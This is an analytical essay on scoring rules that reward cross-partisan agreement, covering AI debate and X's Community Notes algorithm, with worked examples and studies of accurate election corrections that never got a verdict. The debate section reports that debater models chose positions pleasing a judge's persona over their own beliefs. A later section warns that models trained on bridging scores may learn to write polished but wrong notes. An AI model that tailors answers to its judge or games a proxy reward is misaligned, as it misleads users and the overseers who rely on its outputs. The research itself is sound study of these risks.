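# Cross-partisan endorsement versus accuracy when the evidence favors one political camp

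## Endorsement, accuracy and questions that favor one camp

A cross-camp rule is a scoring rule that rewards a statement or argument only, or mainly, when judges from rival political camps endorse it. A camp is a political group whose approval the rule counts separately. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where the camps are usually Democrats and Republicans, or more loosely left and right. The best-known example is the rule used by Community Notes, the system on the social network X that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. A cross-camp rule could also score AI debate, a method for supervising AI systems in which two of them argue before a judge.

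Rules that reward cross-partisan endorsement can fail on one-sided questions, where one camp welcomes the best-supported answer and the other dislikes it. If the camp that dislikes the answer (the resisting camp) withholds its endorsement, a correct answer can go unrewarded however good the evidence.

### Unwelcome answers on the right and on the left

The political right is the camp that resists the evidence on whether human activity is warming the planet. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, called human influence on warming unequivocal in its 2021 assessment. Republicans have been much slower than Democrats to accept this, and accepting it would weaken the case for the energy policy most of them favor. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026), 71% of Republicans want the country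 to prioritize oil, coal and gas over wind and solar power, while 83% of Democrats want the reverse.

The evidence on the safety of nuclear power is less welcome on the left. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares energy sources by deaths per terawatt-hour, which is about as much energy as a European town of 150,000 people uses in a year. Supplying that town with coal would kill about 25 people a year, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power would kill one person every 33 years. The nuclear rate includes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima. Estimates of the Chernobyl toll vary widely, and the figures exclude radiation exposure from mining. But even if both accidents had killed ten times as many people, nuclear power would cause roughly 0.3 deaths per terawatt-hour, still far below coal's 25.

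Democrats worry slightly more than Republicans about nuclear safety. In ecoAmerica's *American Climate Perspectives Survey 2025 Volume V Toplines* (2025), 52% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans were concerned "a lot" about nuclear health and safety. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 42% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power. That 10-point gap was the narrowest for any of six energy sources, while the gap for wind was 59 points. Nuclear safety is therefore a mild case of a question that favors one camp. A debater defending the safety record would meet doubters in both parties, and might fail to win agreement for reasons that have little to do with party.

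Elections provide a clearer pair of examples. In November 2018, a YouGov poll found that 67% of Democrats thought it definitely or probably true that Russia had tampered with vote tallies to get Donald Trump elected (Washington Examiner, 2018). The following July, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Efforts Against Election Infrastructure* (2019) devoted a section to the lack of evidence for this. The suspicion was understandable, because Russia had directed extensive activity against state and local election systems. But the committee had "seen no evidence that any votes were changed", according to a summary from the Office of Senator Warner (2019), the committee's senior Democrat.

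Many Republicans held a similar belief about the 2020 election. Georgia recounted its presidential ballots by hand and confirmed Joe Biden's win there, and Trump's own attorney general, William Barr, said in December 2020 that the Justice Department had not found fraud on a scale that could have changed the outcome. Yet in YouGov's *Half of Republicans say 2020 presidential election was rigged* (2026), 50% of Republicans said the election was rigged, compared with 9% of Democrats. The two polls aren't exactly comparable, because "rigged" is a looser term than "tampered with vote tallies" and some respondents may have been thinking of something other than the count. Still, in both cases a large part of one party believed, against the evidence, that the other party had won the presidency because of cheating.

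The Senate finding on the 2016 tallies was also bipartisan. The handful of senators who agreed on it had spent two years on hearings and intelligence reports, while most Democratic voters had recently told a pollster the opposite. How a cross-camp rule treats a one-sided question therefore depends partly on which members of each camp judge it and how much they have read.

### Debate, and the judge's politics

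*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced AI debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to check directly. Two AI systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each system to win as often as it can.

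The running example is a choice of vacation. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, recommend Alaska and Bali respectively, and Bali sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge knew none of this at the start and would have chosen wrongly if the exchange had stopped before Bob's reply. Each debater has a reason to bring up whatever the other left out, and the exchange ends when one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind.

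The hope depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They call the claim an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. In their small experiment, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit, one at a time, to an image classifier acting as judge. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The experiment did not test judges with partisan loyalties.

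They also gave a mathematical reason for optimism, which shows the judge's role. The judge is a procedure *H* that returns yes or no. Working alone, it computes *H(q)* for a question *q*. If one AI system may offer a supporting argument *x*, the answer is yes when there exists an *x* such that *H(q, x)* is yes. If an opponent may then reply with *y*, the first system needs an argument that holds up against every possible reply, meaning there exists an *x* such that for all *y*, *H(q, x, y)* is yes. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". With enough turns and perfect play, a judge capable only of quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

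All of that power depends on *H* being right about the last, simplest step. Suppose there are two judges, one from each camp, who disagree on some questions even at that step, because one trusts the agency that counted the ballots and the other does not. More turns don't help on those questions, because even if the debaters narrow the dispute to a single fact, the judges will still disagree about it.

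People probably do split in this way. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, found correlational and experimental evidence that people's values shape their beliefs about what scientists agree on, including on climate change and nuclear waste. This is a problem for debate, because debaters would like to end on short, checkable statements such as appeals to expert consensus. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical paper, uses the choice between two immigration policies as one example of a question where misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer.

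Debaters may also adjust to the judge. In the original proposal, they choose their own answers. Many later experiments assign the sides so that someone always defends the weaker answer, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) did with human debaters. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) let models choose again. It first established what a model believed, then gave the judge a persona and asked the model which position it would like to defend. The models tended to pick the position that suited the judge's persona over the one that matched their prior beliefs. This was a stated preference in an experiment, and nobody had trained the models to please these particular judges. Training them to win debates would presumably strengthen this tendency.

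Whatever the judges rewarded in training would also shape the system's answers in ordinary use. Irving and colleagues note that the debate is unnecessary once training is over, because the system can simply give its opening answer. The user then sees that answer without an opposing argument.

Most experiments on debate have ignored judges' prior beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) took them into account in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while under consultancy it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The skeptics' accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% under debate, about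 as much as the mainstream judges' did.

The result shows that debate can help people with unorthodox views. Before the debates, though, the skeptics were right 62.0% of the time and the mainstream judges 64.2%, so neither group started out badly wrong on these claims as a whole. The result is therefore weaker evidence about questions on which most of one camp starts out wrong. The groups were also sorted by their views on COVID-19, not by party.

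### Why ask both camps

Suppose a panel has nine judges, six from one camp and three from the other, and a simple majority decides. The larger camp wins every question that divides the camps cleanly, and a debater trained on those verdicts learns what that camp likes to hear. Balancing the panel removes the built-in majority, but the outcome then depends on a few judges who waver, or on which camp turns out in greater numbers. The obvious fix is to count the camps separately and require support from each. An argument that appeals only to one camp's loyalties then fails, so a debater has to look for something both camps can accept, which on many questions will be the evidence.

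Requiring support from both parties lets either one block a correction as well as a false claim. In 2018, a panel of Democrats might well have endorsed the false claim that Russia altered the 2016 vote tallies, and a requirement of Republican support would have blocked it. But the requirement of Democratic support could equally have blocked the statement that there was no evidence of altered votes, since two-thirds of Democrats leaned toward believing that Russia had altered them.

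### Community Notes

No one has published results from training AI debaters at scale under a cross-camp rule, so most of what is known comes from Community Notes, which X launched in 2021. Volunteer contributors write short notes that add context to a post, usually with sources, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) describes how an algorithm then selects the notes found helpful by raters who have typically disagreed in the past, and X shows only those notes to everyone under the post. The algorithm computes a bridging score, which estimates how helpful raters find a note after removing the effect of their viewpoints. Raters don't state their party. The algorithm infers their viewpoints from past ratings, so its camps are groups of people who rate alike, and they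 match the political parties only roughly.

X's Community Notes provides the best available evidence on cross-camp rules for two reasons. X publishes the notes and the ratings, so outside researchers can check which accurate notes failed and who voted them down. The system also operates at scale on live political disputes, with raters who care about the outcome. Meta has adopted the same approach for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and YouTube and TikTok have been testing their own versions.

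Community Notes differs from debate in several ways, however. A note's author has no opponent who must answer, and unlike the judges in the COVID-19 study, raters cannot question the author before they vote. Raters also choose which notes to rate, while debate judges are assigned their cases. Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which covers tone and relevance as well as truth. A debate judge has to name a winner, but Community Notes can leave a note without a verdict indefinitely, and many notes remain in that state. Some of the failures on X might therefore disappear if a good opponent pressed the resisting camp's raters on the evidence. Others might get worse, because a debater being trained gets far more practice at pleasing its judges than a volunteer who writes notes.

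The two systems are becoming more alike. Li and colleagues, three of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose having language models write notes and learn from the community's feedback. A reward model would predict how various types of users would rate a draft, turn the predictions into an expected bridging score, and use that score as the reward. They also suggest having one AI system attack a note and another defend it, to help human raters decide. They warn that if rated helpfulness and accuracy are not perfectly correlated, a model trained to maximize the score could become very good at writing polished notes that are wrong.

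### Truth, trust and protection against capture

People who favor cross-camp rules want different things from them. Some want the rules to pass accurate statements and reject inaccurate ones. Others care more that people in both camps accept the verdicts as fair. Li and colleagues lean this way when they base the legitimacy of Community Notes on who evaluates the notes. A designer may also want to prevent capture, in which one camp pushes its own claims through by outnumbering the other or organizing its raters.

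In the vote-tally example, a cross-camp rule would have protected well against capture, since neither party could have imposed its story. It might not have harmed trust, because neither party would have seen the system endorse something it rejected. It would have served truth only in part, because it would have kept a false claim from passing but left a reader who wanted to know whether Russia changed any votes without an answer. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on what the verdicts are for. A platform deciding what to print under a stranger's post has some reason to stay silent when its users disagree. Someone training an AI system to answer questions has much less reason, because the system will have to say something when a user asks.

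How much accuracy is lost by requiring both camps to endorse an answer depends on two things. The first is whether accurate answers that one camp resists eventually win its agreement, perhaps with stronger evidence or more careful wording, or never do. The second is what an AI debater learns under the rule. A system rewarded only when both camps approve might learn to put accurate answers in terms that each can accept, or it might learn false balance, presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence for them is unequal.

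## How the bridging score is computed

Community Notes began as a pilot called Birdwatch on what was then Twitter. At first, a note passed if at least 84% of its ratings were favorable. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), who worked at Twitter, acknowledged that coordinated groups could exploit this rule and introduced the bridging score to replace it. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, date the switch to February 28, 2022. They found that the new rule gave a verdict on a smaller share of notes than the old one.

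### The model

The algorithm turns each rating into a number: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It then tries to predict every rating with one formula:

predicted rating = global average + rater leniency + note intercept + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The global average is a baseline for how readily people mark notes as helpful. Rater leniency raises the prediction for someone who likes most notes and lowers it for someone who likes few. The two viewpoints are positions on a line with zero in the middle. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides, so the formula predicts that people will favor notes from their own side. The note intercept is the bridging score, and it is high when people rate a note better than the other terms predict.

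The fitting procedure estimates these values from the ratings. It starts from arbitrary guesses, compares the predicted ratings with the real ones, adjusts every value slightly to reduce the squared errors, and repeats. Raters end up close together on the line if they consistently rate the same notes alike, and far apart if they consistently disagree. The calculation doesn't use the text of the note or the rater's party. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) points out that it also doesn't use who wrote the post or who wrote the note. Chance determines which end of the line is positive, since reversing every sign would leave the predictions unchanged.

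The procedure also penalizes large values, a standard technique called regularization that reduces overfitting to a few ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the full expression that the algorithm minimizes, which is the sum of the squared prediction errors, plus 0.15 times the squares of the global average, the leniency values and the note intercepts, plus 0.03 times the squares of the viewpoints. Because an intercept is penalized five times as heavily as a viewpoint of the same size, the algorithm explains ratings by viewpoint wherever it can. A note gets a high intercept only when viewpoints can't account for its good ratings, which generally means that people on both sides gave them.

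In the core model, a note reaches Helpful status when its intercept is at least 0.40. Bertani and colleagues put the cutoff for rejecting a note at −0.08, while *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives −0.05. Notes in between carry the label "Needs More Ratings", however many ratings they have. The algorithm recalculates the scores as ratings arrive, so a note on display can later lose Helpful status.

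X has added other checks over the years, including a filter on raters, separate models for particular topics and groups of users, and a requirement that the note's viewpoint lie within 0.5 of zero (Andreou and Sirivianos, *Two Fault Lines*, 2026). X has made its code public, and *Request a Note* (2025) reran the selection algorithm and got the same status as X for 99.7% of notes.

### An invented example

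Suppose four-fifths of the raters belong to camp A and the rest to camp B. Everyone in camp A has a viewpoint of +1, and everyone in camp B has a viewpoint of −1. The global average is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient (so leniency is zero), and there is no regularization.

| | Camp A's average rating | Camp B's average rating | Plain average of all ratings | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
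| Note 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Note 2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.525 |

Note 1's intercept and viewpoint must satisfy two equations: 0.2 + intercept + note viewpoint = 0.95 for camp A's ratings, and 0.2 + intercept − note viewpoint = 0.05 for camp B's. Adding them cancels the viewpoint and leaves 0.4 + 2 × intercept = 1.00, so the intercept is 0.30. The note's viewpoint is then 0.45, far toward camp A's side. The same steps give Note 2 an intercept of 0.525 and a viewpoint of only 0.025.

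A plain average ranks Note 1 higher because camp A has more raters and rates it highly. Bridging ranks Note 2 higher, and only Note 2 clears 0.40. The intercept in this example is the midpoint between the two camps' averages, minus the global average, so the size of each camp doesn't affect it. This gives bridging a protection against capture that a vote count lacks. If camp A recruited until it had 95% of the raters, Note 1's plain average would rise to 0.905, but its intercept would stay at 0.30. Even if every member of camp A rated the note helpful, the intercept would reach only 0.325.

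Camp B's power to block is limited, though. With camp A at 0.95, Note 1 would pass once camp B's average reached 0.25, which could mean that a quarter of its raters found the note helpful and the rest did not. If 20 of 100 raters were in camp B, that would take four more helpful ratings from the camp. A cross-camp rule of this kind therefore doesn't require a majority of the resisting camp, but it makes a few of its members very influential when the camp is small. Four people who had built up a camp B rating history to use later would have the same influence. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) raise a related concern in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*. Once the model has accounted for ideology, it gives all raters equal influence on the estimate of a note's quality, so careless or strategic raters can distort it.

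Regularization matters most when one camp hasn't voted. Suppose nobody in camp B has rated Note 1 yet. Camp A's average is 0.75 above the global average, and the formula could put that gap down to the intercept, to the note's viewpoint, or to any mixture of the two. The penalty settles the matter. At five to one, the cheapest mixture is an intercept of about 0.125 and a viewpoint of about 0.625, so the note falls far short of Helpful status. (If the raters had been nearer the middle of the line, more of the gap would have gone to the intercept.)

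With equal penalties, the intercept would have been about 0.375, three times as high. X's researchers penalized intercepts more heavily to reduce the risk of displaying poor notes. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call the exact ratio arbitrary and point out that changing it would change how many notes appear to foster consensus. The platform's choice of ratio therefore partly determines the share of disputed notes that never get a verdict.

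### Accuracy is not in the formula

In the simplified model, an accurate note and a false one get the same intercept if the same people give them the same ratings. For example, a note under a post claiming that Russia altered the vote tallies in 2016 might cite the Senate Intelligence Committee, which saw no evidence of this. If Republican raters give the note an average of 0.95 and Democratic raters give it 0.05, its intercept is 0.30. A note falsely accusing a Democratic senator of taking bribes would also get 0.30 if the same people gave it the same ratings. Similarly, a note citing Georgia's 2020 hand recount would tie with a false accusation against a Republican senator if Democrats liked both and Republicans liked neither.

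These ratings are invented, and real raters might well treat the notes differently. Some Democrats would presumably see that the committee's finding is sound, rate the accurate note helpful, and reject the smear. If a quarter of them did, the accurate note would pass and the smear would not, but the formula would contribute nothing to that difference. Any connection between the score and the truth has to come from the raters and, when the evidence favors one camp, largely from raters in the other. The same would be true if a developer used the score as a reward for an AI system.

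Wojcik and colleagues warned that large groups might agree that a misleading note was helpful because it fit what they already believed. They therefore tested the selected notes in survey experiments with representative samples of Twitter users. The experiments measured whether people who saw a note became less likely to agree with the misleading claim in the post, and whether people with different politics found the note helpful. The researchers had compared several families of algorithms, and they chose this one because it did best on informing readers and on broad appeal. Evidence about what readers learned influenced the choice of formula, but it is not used to score individual notes.

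The rule may also change how people rate. Since September 2022, new contributors have had to earn the right to write notes by rating in line with the eventual verdicts. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after this change. The smaller camp's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and the positions of those who remained moved toward the center. The researchers interpret this as conformity by people who expected to be outvoted and began to rate as they thought the verdict would go.

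Bertani and colleagues studied an earlier period, the seven months after bridging replaced the vote count, and also found that the camps became less distinct. They interpret this more favorably, suggesting that rewarding agreement across camps may have encouraged people to look beyond their own side. Both studies compare ratings before and after a change on a platform that was also changing in other ways, so neither shows why the ratings changed. The reason matters because agreement from someone who is guessing the verdict is weak evidence that the note is right.

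### Whether the line is political

The line could reflect something other than politics, such as a taste for short notes. Researchers can't look up which party a rater supports, because X doesn't link contributors' ratings to their public accounts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti instead fitted the core model to 133 million ratings and compared each note's position on the line with the politics of the person whose post it addressed.

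In the United States, 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and 94.6% of those on posts by Democratic members fell on the other. The figures were lower for ordinary users who followed at least ten members of Congress, at 85.1% for those following mostly Republicans and 82.2% for those following mostly Democrats. Contributors' average positions on the line also correlated strongly (0.74) with an outside organization's ratings of the political bias of the news outlets they cited in their notes.

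This is good evidence that the main American divide on Community Notes is partisan. It doesn't show that the viewpoint reliably measures any one person's politics. Bertani and colleagues warn against using the viewpoint that way because rating patterns may also reflect other kinds of disagreement.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti repeated the test in 13 countries, measuring how well an account's position on the country's main political divide predicted which side of the line its notes would fall on. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average was about 0.81, with a low of 0.73 in Israel. The nature of the divide varied by country. In France, left–right position predicted the side fairly well (0.79), while attitudes toward elites hardly predicted it (0.59). In Argentina, attitudes toward elites were the better predictor, at 0.86 compared with 0.68 for left–right position. A note that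 bridges the camps in Argentina has therefore drawn support from both critics and defenders of the establishment, which may not be the same as drawing support from both left and right.

### What a single axis misses

Someone can share a party's politics and still disagree with most of its members about whether to believe a public health agency. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether a single scale can represent both political disagreement and disagreement about whom to believe. In September 2026 they reported refitting the core model with two positions for each rater and note instead of one, using 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters.

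Adding an axis always lets a model fit its own data better, so the researchers held back 2% of the ratings and tested how well the model predicted them. The typical error, on the scale from 0 to 1, was 0.376 with no viewpoints, 0.294 with one axis and 0.278 with two. Adding a third axis, which they tried on a later, smaller release of the data, reduced the error by less than 0.001. When they shuffled the ratings at random and refitted the model, including viewpoints did not improve its predictions.

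The second axis might still have reflected a note's subject rather than the rater's outlook. To test this, Andreou and Sirivianos removed all notes they had classed as about COVID-19 or Ukraine, estimated raters' positions from eight other topics, and used those positions to predict ratings on the two excluded topics. The second axis reduced the prediction error on both, and by more than the first axis did. Someone's ratings of notes on immigration, guns or scams evidently help predict how they will rate a note on vaccines, beyond what can be predicted from their position on the first axis.

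Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the main axis as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions. Notes on immigration divide raters sharply along the political axis but fall near the middle of the second, while notes on COVID-19 fall well away from the middle on both. The evidence for a second kind of disagreement is stronger than the evidence for any particular interpretation of it, since they inferred the "trust" label from where topics fall and had no direct measure of anyone's trust in institutions. They also concede that part of the axis may be regional or linguistic.

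Notes that divide people along this second axis rarely appear on X. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. The most divisive notes also had low intercepts when the model was fitted with two axes, so they would have failed the current rule with either one axis or two. Some may have been less helpful.

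A one-axis model can miss a split within each party, as the invented numbers from earlier show. Suppose half of each party trusts health agencies and gives a vaccine note an average rating of 0.9, while the other half gives it 0.1. Each party then averages 0.5, so the one-axis model assigns the note an intercept of 0.30 and a viewpoint of zero, the same values it would assign if everyone in both parties had found the note mediocre. A two-axis model also assigns an intercept of 0.30, but it places the note at 0.40 on the trust axis, which reflects that one group found it very helpful and the other did not.

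If 80% of each party trusted the agencies, the two models would give different verdicts. Each party would average 0.74, and the one-axis intercept would be 0.54, enough for Helpful status. The two-axis intercept would still be 0.30. With a single axis, the majority decides a dispute that divides each party, as it did under the old vote count.

Whether that is a flaw depends on who is right. If the vaccine note is accurate, using a single axis keeps a minority from blocking it, and adding the trust axis to the rule would create a new resisting camp. If the agencies are wrong, the people who distrust them may be the only ones to object, and the single axis lets the majority override them. Andreou and Sirivianos leave the choice open, but note that requiring agreement on both axes would be stricter than the present rule, while requiring it on either one would be more permissive.

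## Accurate corrections that never won agreement

Los Angeles held its mayoral primary on June 2, 2026, and Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative challenger, was running second in the early count. Posts then spread on X falsely claiming that a batch of 24,000 newly counted votes included none for him, and many people took this as proof of fraud. Community Notes should have been able to correct the rumor easily.

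In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, Renée DiResta (2026), who studies election rumors, traced this one to a one-minute delay in the Associated Press's automated feed of results. On the night of June 3, the feed first added a total of about 24,000 votes for a group of candidates that included the incumbent, Karen Bass, and a challenger from the left, Nithya Raman. Someone took a screenshot before the feed added the votes for another group, which included Pratt, a minute later.

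Over the two steps, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, Bass 12,850 and Raman 9,521. The update that supposedly gave Pratt no votes had given him nearly half of those added for the three candidates.

Anyone could check this on the county's results page. The Democratic governor's press office called the rumor a lie. Bill Essayli, the US attorney in Los Angeles and a member of the Trump administration, also contradicted it. He reviewed the county's records and said that every candidate had received votes in every update. But Elon Musk, who owns X, had already boosted accounts making the claim, and the rumor eventually reached the president.

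DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, citing sources such as the county's results, and eight argued that it was true. None of the 60 had reached Helpful status when DiResta downloaded the data on June 10, and in October she wrote that none had cleared the rating process.

X labels such notes "Needs More Ratings" whether they lack ratings or agreement. NoteTracker, a dashboard from Toronto Metropolitan University, separates the two cases. It classed nearly all of the Pratt notes as "No Consensus", meaning they had plenty of ratings but not enough agreement across camps.

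The rule also blocked inaccurate notes. An AI tool that X provides for drafting notes initially wrote that the results did show a batch with no votes for Pratt, apparently because the screenshot matched what news sites had briefly displayed. Neither that draft nor the eight notes defending the rumor won agreement. Readers saw 29 false posts with no note attached.

DiResta argues that a camp determined to believe a claim can veto even a basic fact check. This is probably right in the Pratt case, but her data can't confirm it. She worked from the notes and their status histories, which don't show how each person rated, so the identity of the resisting camp is inferred from who was spreading the rumor. She also chose the case because the notes had failed. Measuring how common such failures are requires a sample of notes that weren't chosen for their outcome.

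### How often notes get a verdict

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analyzed the 1.9 million notes that contributors had written by March 2025. Of those arguing that a post was misleading, 12.0% reached Helpful status, 2.8% were rejected by raters, and the other 85.2% never got a verdict.

Notes about elections did worse than that. The researchers used keywords to find notes about four national elections, written between a month before each vote and a week after it, and compared them with all notes from the same periods.

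| Election | Election notes that reached Helpful status | All notes in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

In the United States, election notes succeeded less than half as often as notes in general, and in the other three countries about a quarter less often. The right-hand column includes the election notes, so the gap between elections and other subjects is slightly wider than it looks. Notes about scams, fraud and impersonation reached Helpful status 39% of the time, and few people in either camp have a political reason to defend a scam.

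The rates are low for prominent accounts on both sides. Contributors had written more than 19,000 notes under Musk's posts, the most for any account, but only 3% of the posts with notes had one that reached Helpful status. For Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign account, the figure was below 0.1%.

Those two percentages leave out posts that the account's owner had deleted, and people often delete a post once a note appears under it. By the time Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected the posts, users had deleted 33.4% of those with a Helpful note and 15.1% of the others. If Musk had deleted posts at these average rates, his true figure would be about 4%. Deletions are therefore unlikely to explain why so few notes appeared under his posts, and the same rates would barely change the Harris figure.

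These rates don't show how many accurate notes failed, because nobody has checked all 1.9 million notes for accuracy. The 85% includes jokes and insults along with careful corrections. Several smaller counts are based on accuracy checks, either of the notes or of the posts they were attached to.

### What the watchdogs counted

*Rated Not Helpful* is the source of the widely quoted claim that 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation never appear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, published the report days before the 2024 presidential election. The report's headline describes the 74% as a share of notes, but it was calculated as a share of posts (209 of 283), and Fortune (2024) reported it that way.

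The researchers started with over a million notes and kept those written between January 1 and August 25, 2024 that contained words such as "ballot" or "voter". They dropped posts whose notes had 150 ratings or fewer in total, which left 3,192 posts. Of these, 283 were in English and made checkable claims about US elections or candidates that independent fact-checkers had found false or misleading. A note counted as accurate if it explained what was wrong with the post, linked to a reputable fact-check and agreed with it. X displayed no note on 209 posts that had at least one accurate note. It did display a note on 20 posts.

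That leaves 54 posts that apparently had no accurate note to display. They count as uncorrected, but they don't show how accurate notes fare. If all 20 displayed notes were accurate, then 229 posts had an accurate note and X failed to show it on 91% of them, so the headline figure understates the failure in this sample. The sample is unusual, though, because it contains only heavily rated posts about voting that had already attracted professional fact-checkers.

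Most of the 209 posts contained claims popular on the right, including 176 with claims that the 2020 election was stolen, that Democrats were importing illegal voters or that voting systems were unreliable. Sixteen contained misleading claims about Donald Trump, and accurate notes on those posts were more likely to displease the left. One of the sixteen, with 8.7 million views, showed a clip of Trump telling a Christian audience it would no longer need to vote, without the rest of his remarks. A note linking to the full video never appeared. Searching for words about voting was bound to find more claims of voter fraud than misleading clips of Trump, so the imbalance is weak evidence of which camp blocks more corrections.

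NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, identified posts on X that spread false claims about the 2026 midterm elections. In October, shortly before the vote, it reported that 93.1% of these posts carried no note, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Only 13 posts had one, which implies a sample of about 188. The 93.1% is a share of sampled posts, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) makes clear, although AFP quotes NewsGuard describing it as a share of false claims. The posts repeated a much smaller number of claims. NewsGuard's tracker listed 27, which had appeared 382 times across 12 platforms, with 55% of the appearances on X, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard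 Says* (2026).

NewsGuard's figure is higher than the Center's, but it is weaker evidence about cross-camp rules. A post can lack a note because raters disagreed or because nobody wrote one. The balance between these causes differed across two samples in *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), a study from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. The first sample was 50 widely shared posts with false or harmful claims about two hurricanes that struck the United States in 2024. Only 10% displayed a note, and half of the rest had at least one proposed note that raters hadn't approved. The second was 50 posts with false claims about the identity of the man who shot at Trump in July 2024. Just over 20% displayed a note, but nobody had proposed one for more than 85% of the rest.

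Meta's version of Community Notes had its first nationwide US election in November 2026. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, published in Indicator, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the vote. An AI model classified 1,669 of them as about US politics, and Mantzarlis agreed with 90% of its classifications in a sample he checked. Political notes can evidently win agreement on Meta's platforms, and some corrected politicians, but many others contained opinions or unnecessary context.

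Outside researchers can't calculate a success rate from these numbers, because Meta publishes only the notes that pass. If raters had deadlocked over 50 accurate notes on a rumor like the one about Pratt, researchers couldn't tell.

### Too few ratings, weak notes and late notes

Some notes fail because too few people rate them, which has little to do with rival camps. A note needs at least five ratings before the algorithm considers it, and 16.9% of the notes in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data had fewer. Even if all of those notes had argued that a post was misleading, they would make up only about 27% of the notes of that kind that never got a verdict.

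A shortage of ratings is an even poorer explanation for the failure of political notes. Political posts made up 65.2% of the posts with notes but attracted 76.6% of the ratings, about 1.75 times as many ratings per post as other subjects received. Every post in the Center's sample had more than 150 ratings across its notes. A political note may instead lack ratings from the other camp, and the scoring formula holds back a note that only one side has rated.

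Sparse ratings can also cause the algorithm to make mistakes, even when every rater is honest. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's algorithm on simulated notes whose true quality they had set. When all 2,000 simulated raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left 1.3% of the helpful ones unpublished. When the researchers spread the ratings as unevenly as on X, so that most raters rated few of the notes, it left more than 40% unpublished, even without any polarization. The two tests also differed in how much the quality of the notes varied, so sparse ratings may not explain the whole increase.

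Many good notes on X may fail because their ratings are too scattered for the algorithm to identify them, which is a serious rival to the partisan explanation for the low overall success rate. But it doesn't explain why election notes do worse than others in the same weeks, even though political posts draw more ratings. The simulation also counted a note as helpful only if it combined high quality with little appeal to one side over the other. An accurate note that one camp welcomed and the other disliked could fail that test by definition. Any such notes that go unpublished are in addition to the 40%.

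Weak notes probably account for more of the failures than a shortage of ratings does. De la Fuente and colleagues examined the 25 notes about the 2024 US elections that had received the most ratings. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards. The other 14 failed at least one of these criteria, so a good rating system should not have published them. A Poynter (2024) review of notes on posts about the same election described most of the notes on some posts as "banal bickering". If election posts attract more bickering than scams do, part of the gap between 6.9% and 39% is due to weaker notes.

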